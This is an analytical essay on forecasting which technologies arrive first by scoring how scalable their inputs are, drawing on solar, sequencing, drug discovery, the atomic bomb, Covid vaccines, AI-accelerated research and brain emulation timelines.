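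Nuclear projects also go over budget more often and by more. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Power Magazine reports that the nuclear projects cost on average 102.5% more than planned, compared with 40.6% for all projects in the study. According to Balkan Green Energy News, overruns were especially common in projects above 1,561 megawatts and had shrunk over time for solar.

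Solar does better than nuclear on several of the properties that make an input scalable. Its makers can run many trials in parallel and get results quickly, and they began with silicon that the chip industry had paid to develop. Solar improved faster even though governments spent far more on nuclear research for decades, so the inputs explanation fits this case better than a simple comparison of research budgets does.

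The difference between nuclear and solar costs has other possible explanations. The Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* argues that nuclear costs look worse when people combine hundreds of reactor designs in a single curve. Gas-cooled reactors, which are relatively simple, clearly got cheaper with experience across several countries. Climateer adds that France and South Korea kept costs modest by repeating standard designs, while American safety rules kept changing. Solar also had help from Germany and Spain, which paid heavily for panels when solar was still one of the most expensive sources of electricity. The Breakthrough Institute thinks material prices and Chinese manufacturers selling below cost may explain some of the decline in solar costs.

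As solar hardware gets cheaper, local costs such as installation make up a growing share of the total, Lena Neij and Gregory Nemet found, according to a summary by IIIEE, a research institute at Lund University. The average cost of solar electricity was 89% lower in 2025 than in 2010, but it did not fall in 2025 itself, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. One flat year is weak evidence of a slowdown, but installers cannot learn from worldwide experience as easily as panel factories can.

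### Sequencing and new drugs

DNA sequencing is a useful case because it used to be slow laboratory work, the kind of input that holds back brain emulation. In the 1990s, laboratories relied on a method from 1977 that sorted DNA fragments by length, and their best machines handled only about a hundred samples at once. The Human Genome Project spent about $2.7 billion over thirteen years to produce the first human genome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing another genome would have cost about $95 million in 2001.

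DNA sequencing machines that came onto the market in the mid-2000s instead attach millions of fragments to a glass surface, copy each one into a small cluster, and build a matching strand on every cluster, one chemical letter at a time. Each letter glows in a particular colour, so a single set of photographs can show the next letter of every fragment. A round of chemistry still takes several minutes, and a long fragment needs many rounds. But each round reads one letter from millions of fragments, or billions in later machines, rather than from a hundred. The transformer made a similar change in AI by doing much more work in each of a limited number of successive steps.

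The institute's estimate fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to $340,000 a year later, as the large sequencing centres switched to the new machines. By 2022 it was $525, about 1/180,000 of the 2001 figure. Computers contributed a lot, because software has to assemble the short pieces into a genome.

Over the same period, drug development hardly benefited from similar improvements in its tools. Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backwards.

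The drop is surprising because some of the work had become much more efficient. According to Scannell and colleagues, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein had also fallen about tenfold. Companies could try far more candidates in the laboratory, but the tests were often bad at predicting which ones would work in patients.

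In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a search for rare successes and found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by just 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. Running more tests in parallel therefore helps little when the tests measure the wrong thing. A sequencing company can check a new machine within days by giving it DNA whose sequence is already known, while a drug company may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment works.

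Scannell and colleagues gave other reasons for the decline. New drugs have to be better than the good, cheap ones that already exist, and regulators have become more cautious after past disasters. Both raise the threshold, so Eroom's law does not show that researchers have become 80 times worse at the same task.

The decline also seems to have stopped around 2010. American regulators approved about twice as many new drugs a year between 2015 and 2024 as in the 2000s. Scannell and other colleagues reported in 2020 that approvals per dollar had risen somewhat, which they attributed partly to better knowledge of which biological targets matter. Cheap sequencing has contributed to that knowledge. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval. But each drug still has to go through those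 trials.

Spending can't easily explain why sequencing improved much faster than drug development. Drug companies worldwide spend well over $200 billion a year on research, while Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, has total sales of about $4 billion a year. This makes the comparison some of the best evidence for the inputs explanation.

But sequencing also shows how hard it is to score inputs in advance. A forecaster in 1995 could easily have classed DNA sequencing as skilled bench work that would always be slow. The patent survey would not have helped much either, since its estimate for the broad domain of enzymatic methods was only 5.6% a year. Scalable inputs also did not keep prices falling at the same speed. The institute's cost estimate fell by only about 12% a year between 2015 and 2022, when Illumina had few serious competitors.

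### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a difficult case for the inputs explanation. In early 1942, nobody could buy the material for a bomb. The two options were uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, and plutonium, which chemists had produced only in amounts too small to see. Neither had a falling price or customers in other industries. Even so, the Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the US Army took charge.

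The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and most of it went to producing one input, fissile material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers enriched uranium, received more than 60%, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State received about a fifth. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, received about 4%.

The managers did not know which method of making the material would work, so they built plants for several at once. One plant at Oak Ridge used 1,152 calutrons, which bend a beam of uranium atoms with a magnet so that the lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. Copper for the magnets was scarce, so the Army borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury. Two other plants used different methods, and engineers eventually ran the three in sequence, with each enriching the output of the one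 before.

The uranium supply had one property of a scalable input, because a thousand calutrons could separate about a thousand times as much as one. It scored badly on price and outside demand, but the government was willing to pay. On a score fixed in 1942, the bomb therefore supports the money explanation. A defender of the inputs explanation could reply that the plants turned uranium-235 into a scalable input, but if forecasters may change a score after the money has been spent, no result could count against the rule.

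Money helped produce the atomic bomb partly because physicists already knew what they were trying to make. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They underestimated the amount but were right that a bomb was practical. Richard Nixon's "war on cancer" began in 1971 with large new budgets but no comparable calculation, and it did not bring a general cure.

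The bomb is relevant to brain emulation because a government that badly wanted a human connectome might get one in much the same way, by building thousands of microscopes instead of calutrons. But it would have no machine to copy if it wanted to record a living brain.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus. Before then, long waits had seemed unavoidable in vaccine development. The fastest earlier example, the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, took about four years.

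Companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps they normally carry out one after another. They prepared large trials before finishing the small ones and made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This is usually too risky, since most candidates fail and a failure would leave the factory useless. Governments removed much of the risk by paying in advance. Many of the waits in ordinary vaccine development therefore existed to save money and were not required by the biology.

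Large trials also produced results faster. Researchers can't tell whether a vaccine works until enough participants catch the disease. Suppose 1% of the people who get a placebo fall ill each month. A trial with 1,500 people on placebo would take ten months to record 150 cases among them, while one with 15,000 would take a month. Pfizer's trial had more than 40,000 participants, about half of whom received a placebo, and the epidemic was spreading quickly.

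Adding volunteers could not remove all of the waiting. The two doses were three weeks apart, and American regulators wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after the second, so the minimum was about 80 days. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for American authorisation 116 days after starting their large trial, which was already fairly close to that minimum.

The case supports both explanations. Public money sped up development, but it could do so because most of the remaining work could run in parallel. The method was also unusually adaptable. These vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, so developers could change the target by changing the sequence and keep most of the manufacturing process.

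COVID-19 vaccines were closer to success at the outset than their short development time suggests. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades, and studies of related coronaviruses had shown them how to keep the spike protein in the right shape. By contrast, scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and have since run several very large vaccine trials, but there is still no licensed vaccine. Starting the next trial sooner does not help much when nobody has a candidate that works.

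### Improving fast and arriving first

A technology can improve quickly and still arrive late if it has a long way to go. If its performance must rise by a factor of G and improves continuously at a rate k, the time it needs is

T = ln(G)/k

The table gives this time in years.

| Improvement needed | 5% a year | 20% a year | 70% a year (about one doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14 | 3.5 | 1 |
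| 1,000-fold | 138 | 35 | 10 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 276 | 69 | 20 |

A technology that needs only a twofold improvement and improves 5% a year will arrive long before one that needs a thousandfold improvement and improves 20% a year. Nuclear power, for example, reached large-scale use decades before solar, even though its inputs were less scalable. Nuclear plants were close to affordable from the start and supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity by the late 1980s. Solar improved much faster but started out more than a thousand times too expensive, and a thousandfold fall in price takes 69 years at 10% a year. By 2024, new solar projects were on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025), but solar still supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity.

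This is a serious problem for the strong claim, which predicts the order of arrival. The evidence from solar panels and sequencing supports a narrower claim about how fast technologies improve. To predict which technology arrives first, a forecaster also has to estimate how far each one is from the threshold.

How far a technology has to go depends on which threshold the forecaster chooses. DNA sequencing passed the first-demonstration threshold around 2001, when scientists published draft human genomes, and became affordable for many medical uses in the 2010s. It has not yet transformed society, and further price drops might not change that, because doctors still don't know what most genetic differences do.

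For technologies that do not exist yet, people may know neither how much improvement is needed nor how fast it will come. Suppose a microscope can place one pair of carbon atoms a minute and has to become 60 million times faster to match one of Drexler's devices. This would take 49 years at the rate Singh and colleagues give for computer chips, or 93 years at 19% a year, the average across their domains. Both figures assume that only speed is missing, but nobody has yet shown how to join the finished parts.

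Fast improvement does make the arrival date less sensitive to errors in estimating how much improvement is needed. If a forecaster underestimates the necessary improvement by a factor of ten, the technology arrives 2.3/k years later than forecast, which is 46 years if it improves at 5% a year but just over three years if it doubles every year. Bostrom's 1998 estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differed by a factor of a thousand. If developers' computing power grew fivefold a year, as training compute has since 2020, it would cover that difference in a little over four years.

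## Can AI remove the bottlenecks of slower technologies?

Anyone who extrapolates a technology's past rate of improvement assumes that the rate won't change. Advanced AI could change it, because all of these fields need skilled researchers, and software that does researchers' work can be copied and run in parallel. Skilled thinking would then become cheap. Experiments, instruments, materials and waiting time would still limit progress, so the next technologies to arrive might be those that need the least of them.

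### Limits on what intelligence can do

The best-known account of what would still hold research back comes from Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, and he proposed asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He listed five things that could limit research in a similar way:

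1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence alone might not help much.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
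4. Constraints from people, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and the need to avoid harming anyone.
5. Physical laws, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing tests on cells that replace tests on animals. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He argued that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so he thought many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He was very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and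 researchers have to repeat them.

Under Amdahl's formula, AI could speed up research tenfold only if the waiting it can't shorten makes up no more than a tenth of the time research takes now. If that share is 30%, even unlimited thinking would speed up research only 3.3 times. Amodei does not estimate the share.

One of his main examples, CRISPR, is also weaker than it looks, because biologists had to wait for some of the data they needed. They had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes this as a sign that cleverer researchers would have got there sooner. But an important clue to its function came in 2005, when researchers matched pieces of CRISPR sequences to the DNA of viruses, and biologists had sequenced very little viral DNA in the 1980s.

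### Skipping experiments

Other people think enough intelligence would get around the waiting too. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks, when AI might put far more intellectual work into them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. The most promising way to avoid an experiment is to predict its result well enough that nobody needs to run it.

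Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments. Each round takes two months of laboratory work and four months of analysis and planning, so the project takes ten years. If AI made the analysis and planning instant, the project would take 40 months, a third of the original time. If AI could also predict the results of three rounds out of four, the remaining five rounds would take ten months, a twelfth of the original time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many rounds researchers could skip.

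AI has already reduced the number of tests needed in protein design. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes Anthropic's work on binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. For one target, 40% of the designs from the Claude Mythos Preview model worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in an earlier competition. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need to test 6 of the model's designs or 80 of the competition's.

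These figures come from Anthropic, and the comparison may not be like for like. The improvement saves more money than time, since a standard laboratory plate has 96 wells and could hold all 80 designs at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's view that AI has advanced more slowly in the life sciences, where checking an answer is expensive, than in mathematics.

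### AlphaFold and its data

AlphaFold is the best-known case of computation replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent about fifty years trying to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022, the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

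Training the network took about eleven days, but it learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been adding to since 1971. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost $17 billion. Physicists and chemists had also spent decades trying to calculate protein shapes from physical principles, with much less success.

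Both sides of the argument can therefore cite AlphaFold as evidence. Without data from decades of experiments, the computing power would have been of little use. But once the data existed, DeepMind could predict more than a thousand times as many structures as laboratories had determined in half a century.

Researchers have no comparable archive for the rules by which synapses change, so a system like AlphaFold for brain emulation would first need years of laboratory work. Mechanosynthesis may need less data, because the physics of small groups of atoms is well understood and computers can simulate simple reactions. AI could probably speed up those simulations a lot, but not the laboratory tests that must follow.

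### Robots in the laboratory

Automation can make the experiments themselves cheaper. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and robots mixed and measured the reactions, but staff still prepared and loaded the materials and improved the procedures.

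The robots could test about 6,000 mixtures in a round, but GPT-5 had only six sets of results to learn from. More robots would have increased the number of mixtures tested in each round without giving GPT-5 more sets of results.

A new method can also sometimes shorten the wait. In July 2025, a group at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that makes tiny crystals in a continuous stream. Instead of waiting for one reaction to finish before starting the next, the equipment changes the conditions as the liquid flows and takes a measurement every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier approach did in the same time. This works for reactions that take seconds or minutes, but it would not help with a cell that needs two months to mature.

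In biology, people still do most of the physical work. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, reported in 2025 that its AI agents had proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. The agents suggested experiments and analysed the results, but people ran the experiments. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which AI agents take on routine work that scientists have to do between discoveries.

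### An enzyme system and a disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery by the company's own biology group. Its scientists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

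Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the same search. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the agents processed 210 million tokens. If these cost $10 to $30 per million, a typical price for text written by a leading model, the search would have cost $2,100 to $6,300.

People did all the laboratory work. They confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules, but they don't yet know what the system does, so calling it a "gene-editing tool" is premature. The results have not yet gone through peer review. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic says Claude was apparently the first to recognise the DNA repeats and a second protein as parts of the same system.

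Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He told CNN that his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of a New York Times report, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself.

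Mestre had also used Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He thinks Claude may have relied on these drafts. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Outsiders can't easily check which account is right. If Claude worked independently, it quickly found something that a specialist group had been studying for years. If it drew on Mestre's drafts, part of what looked like the result of a little computation came from his group's research. In both cases, Claude depended on DNA sequences and an experiment that other scientists had already paid for, and the next step is more laboratory work.

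### Brain emulation after advanced AI

Amodei thought mind uploading would probably take longer than the 5 to 10 years he gave for his other predictions, even with powerful AI. The LessWrong user djbinder made a more detailed estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), concluding that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human mental work) arrived tomorrow, a human brain emulation would probably still take at least about a year. The essay draws mainly on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and djbinder used Claude extensively for the rough calculations, so the estimate is best treated as informed but approximate.

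The estimate assumes that superintelligent AI does the analysis and makes tracing neurons almost free. The remaining steps are physical, and most of them have to happen in order.

| Step | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature | 3–12 |
| Test the method on mice | Researchers scan a brain, emulate it, compare its behaviour and correct mistakes | 2–4 |
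| Scan a human brain | Tissue chemistry takes several weeks, and imaging follows | 2–4 |

These ranges total 7 to 20 months. djbinder gives a very optimistic estimate of about six months, which seems to assume that some steps overlap, and says it could easily take more than twelve.

In the first step, researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure their molecules. The measurement destroys the neuron, so following a change over a week requires separate neurons for each day. If simulations can replace most of the experiments, two batches might be enough, one to work out the rules and one to check them. That would take three to six months. Otherwise, researchers might need three or four batches, which would take six to twelve months. More incubators would produce more neurons but wouldn't make them mature faster.

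The mouse test has to come before the human scan because scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not correct a mistake. The estimate allows only weeks to scan a mouse, but according to the McGovern Institute at MIT, researchers expect mapping the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

Most of this gap comes from the equipment. With expansion microscopy and faster optics, one microscope would need about seven years to scan a mouse brain, compared with 16,000 years for a human brain. Around 90 such microscopes could scan the mouse brain in four weeks, but nobody has built one yet.

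A human scan in four months would take at least 48,000 of these microscopes, and one in two months would take 96,000.

### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends heavily on how soon the microscopes are available. In djbinder's plan, factories would make them while researchers studied the neurons, so manufacturing would add no time to the total. That would require developing a new instrument and producing tens of thousands of them in 3 to 12 months. According to the essay's appendix, the world currently makes a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Even AI companies with plenty of money need about two years to build a large data centre, so this schedule may be the plan's weakest assumption.

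Nobody knows how many measurements of neurons would be enough, either. According to djbinder, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Making more measurements would not necessarily take longer, because laboratories could make many of them in parallel. But if researchers needed the results from one batch to decide what to measure in the next, each extra batch would add one to three months.

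Simulation could reduce the number of batches of real neurons that researchers need. By djbinder's estimate, a simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though it may also provide more useful information. A superintelligent AI might find much more efficient ways to simulate a synapse, but it might be unable to make living neurons mature faster. If the optimists about replacing experiments are right about emulation, better simulation is the most plausible reason. Even then, djbinder expects that researchers would need at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulated rules.

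The shortest estimate also assumes that everything works the first time. Suppose the three steps take three, two and two months, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. Researchers would get through all three without a failure only one time in eight. On average, the work would take 14 months instead of seven. Testing the method on monkeys first would add more time, and so would a legal dispute over scanning a human volunteer, since the scan would kill them.

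The one-year estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast, which makes it compatible with Amodei's view. Emulation could be physically possible within a year of advanced AI and still take more than a decade in practice.

### When gains don't multiply

Schons, who led the research behind much of this estimate, expects AI to speed up parts of brain emulation enormously. But he doubts that these gains would multiply across "a pipeline with dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". Suppose emulation requires 30 steps of one month each, and AI makes 25 of them a hundred times as fast. The total time would fall from 30 months to 5.25, less than a sixfold speedup. Making the same 25 steps another hundred times as fast would save only about a week.

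Schons also points to skills that scientists acquire through years of hands-on practice and to the chance that new findings will make the task harder. For example, researchers might discover that modelling a neuron accurately requires labelling hundreds of kinds of molecule instead of a few. If each extra round of labelling meant another round of imaging, the scan would take longer or need more microscopes.

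Schons's forecast of the late 2040s starts from today's field and assumes better AI tools and much larger budgets, while djbinder's estimate of about a year starts from the day a superintelligence exists. djbinder largely agrees with Schons about progress before then, but they may still disagree about how practical skill would be acquired. The shorter schedule would be more plausible if a superintelligence could learn to prepare brain tissue from written procedures and a few robotic trials than if it had to learn by making mistakes, as people do, since each mistake could add weeks.

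### Affordable emulation

A first emulation would also be very expensive to run. djbinder estimates that it would use 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the central figure of $40,000, an emulation running at one to five times the speed of a living brain would do an hour's worth of human thinking for $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Cheaper chips or a simplified emulation could narrow the gap, but an AI built directly for the work would probably still be cheaper.

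If advanced AI arrives before brain emulation, it could do much of the skilled research needed to build emulations, but it could also already be doing most of the work people would have wanted them for. That would reduce demand for emulations. Hanson's economy of emulated workers depends on emulations being cheaper than the alternatives, which would then include AI.

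## How could input scalability be used to forecast the next arrivals?

Nobody knows how much AI will speed up the other technologies, but a forecaster can already list the inputs each one still needs and how quickly people can get more of them. Writing the list in 2026 prevents anyone from adjusting it later to fit the winner. That kind of hindsight is the main problem with drawing lessons from AI's lead.

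### The procedure

1. Fix the threshold. Choose first demonstration, affordable use or transformative effect, and describe it precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it has happened.
2. List every necessary input, including those that nobody sells yet.
3. Score each input from 0 to 2 on price, speed of supply growth, parallel use, length of the trial cycle and demand from other industries. The maximum is 10.
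4. Find the lowest-scoring input that nothing else can replace. An average would be misleading, because a perfect score for compute would hide the lack of brain recordings.
5. Estimate how much more of that input the technology needs and how fast the supply is growing. Add any unavoidable waits to get a range of dates.
6. Compare the ranges and calculate the probability of each order.

A technology may need only a little more of its lowest-scoring input, so another input may be the last to be ready. It is therefore safer to estimate when each of the two or three lowest-scoring inputs will be ready and use the latest date.

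### How far to trust a trend

For an input with a price history, step 5 can start from the past trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate. After a bad year, nothing in the model brings the cost back to its old path, so the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

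K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which puts the forecast further off each year. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m, and the drift term is larger at longer horizons.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Starting from various past dates, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because years of fast and slow progress tend to come in streaks. A version of the model that allows for streaks fitted well, though Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the streaks to match the same errors. At horizons beyond 11 years,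 progress was also somewhat slower than forecast.

The solar panel data contained 33 yearly changes, with an average price fall of 10% a year and a K of 0.15. With streaks included, the typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 1.6 after five years, 2.1 after ten and 3.2 after twenty. With only five yearly changes, the twenty-year error would be a factor of 7. The central forecast implied a price of about $0.27 a watt in 2024, with a 95% range of $0.06 to $1.24. Factories were selling panels for roughly $0.10 a watt by then, which was within the range but far below the central forecast.

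The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar panels but was not getting cheaper on average. If solar prices kept following their trend, they would match the rival's after 11 years. If the rival's price stayed fixed, solar would have a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years and a 78% chance after twenty.

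Basing forecasts on cumulative production instead of time would probably not improve them much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two kinds of forecast mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

These error ranges are too narrow for a technology that does not exist yet. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster cannot know in advance whether a new technology's cost will fall like solar power's or rise like nuclear power's. The method also requires price data, and there are none for brain emulations because nobody sells them.

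### Sandberg's model of emulation

Without a price history, a forecaster can model each input separately. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures with random values for each input. In each future, emulation arrives when the last of three inputs is ready:

T = the latest of T(hardware), T(scanning) and T(neuroscience)

For hardware, the model draws a level of biological detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for the price of computing that eventually levels off. Work on scanning and neuroscience begins with the launch of a serious project at a random date within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. Sandberg gave neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he thought it was the hardest part to estimate.

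Assuming emulation arrives at all, Sandberg's median date for it was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last input to be ready in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These results depend heavily on the curve for computing. With older price data, the median was 2059, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck. With a simple exponential curve, which fit a slower rate of improvement, the median was 2115. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that in the main version, the cost of computing stops falling within decades and a project's budget never grows. He found it very implausible that artificial computing would remain more expensive than brains forever.

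Twelve years later, the assumption about hardware looks too pessimistic. The 20,000 chips that Schons thinks a human brain would need might cost $600–800 million, at $30,000 to $40,000 each. That is already within Sandberg's budget. However, he expected emulation to need more detailed models of neurons, which could require a hundred times as much computing.

The assumption about scanning looks too optimistic. Sandberg set no limit on the scanning budget, and noted that adding one might improve the model. Mapping a human brain could cost a hundred times the largest computing budget he allowed, so his ten years would apply only to a project that could afford this. He was right to be so uncertain about neuroscience, where the shortage of data from living brains is now the main obstacle.

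His median is still within Schons's range. But if hardware had been the main obstacle, as it was in most of Sandberg's futures, the chips bought for AI would have brought emulation much closer. So it is useful to publish the bottleneck along with the date, because people can check the bottleneck decades earlier.

The bottleneck also affects the delay between the first emulation and affordable ones. If hardware is the last input to be ready, the first emulation may cost up to $1 billion to run, and affordable ones will come later. If neuroscience is last, computing may already be cheap enough for many people to afford emulations as soon as the first one works.

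### The probability of an order

Two forecasts with overlapping ranges can still give a fairly confident order. Suppose the logarithm of each waiting time follows a normal distribution, so that taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. If technologies A and B have median waits of m_A and m_B, and the logarithms have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, then

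P(A first) = Φ( ln(m_B/m_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With median waits of 10 years for A and 20 years for B, and a σ of 0.7 for each, the 80% ranges are 4 to 25 years and 8 to 49 years. If the two waits are independent, A arrives first about 76% of the time, despite the large overlap.

The two waits are often correlated. Better AI might make both technologies arrive sooner, and a long recession might delay both. With a correlation of 0.8, A's chance of arriving first rises to about 94%, because most surprises move both dates in the same direction and leave A ahead. If the technologies compete for the same engineers or money, progress on one may slow the other. A correlation of −0.5 would lower A's chance to 72%.

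A forecaster can therefore be quite unsure of both dates and quite sure of the order.

### General-purpose robots

The following assessments use affordable use as the threshold. The scores and dates are the author's own judgements, not published forecasts.

A general-purpose robot is one that can do most household and light manual jobs in places it has not seen before. It becomes affordable when customers can rent one for less per hour than they would pay a person for the same work.

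Robots can use the chips and many of the methods developed for AI, but there was no web-sized collection of recorded hand movements to train them on. The usual way to collect such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, so each hour of data takes an hour of both the person's and the robot's time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, calls this "slow, costly, and hardware-bound". *Mind to Hand* (2025) also attributes the shortage of robot data to physical constraints and the cost of labelling.

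Xiaomi got around much of this by giving people handheld grippers with cameras attached. These people recorded more than 100,000 hours of ordinary tasks in homes, shops, offices and factories, and an AI model labelled all of it in about two weeks. To adapt the result to real robots, Xiaomi then used about 10,000 hours of other data, including about 7,200 from its own robots. In tests on a 20,000-hour subset, more data helped more than a larger model, which suggests data is the tighter limit.

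Other groups have found similar gains. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising on three types of robot as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots completed an average of 30% of a task after training on 1,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people, and 71% after 20,000 hours.

The EgoScale figures allow a rough estimate of how much data robots might need. The unfinished share of the task fell from 70% to 29% with twenty times the data. Two data points can't establish that it will keep falling at that rate, but if it does, 95% completion would take about 8 million hours of video, which would cost $160 million at $20 an hour. Reaching 99% would take about 1.9 billion hours and cost about $37 billion. Reliability would therefore be expensive, but companies could buy the data in bulk.

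More hours of similar training data may not be enough to keep improving robots. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found that when simulated robots were trained to stack cups, extra demonstrations in a fixed set of simulated rooms eventually stopped helping. Adding more varied rooms kept helping, even with the same number of demonstrations, and so did corrections based on the robots' failures. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that most scaling research has tried to make robots more versatile, while their precision is still limited by the manipulation data they learn from. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes scaling laws in robotics as largely an open question, although it mentions one model trained on more than a million hours of human and robot video.

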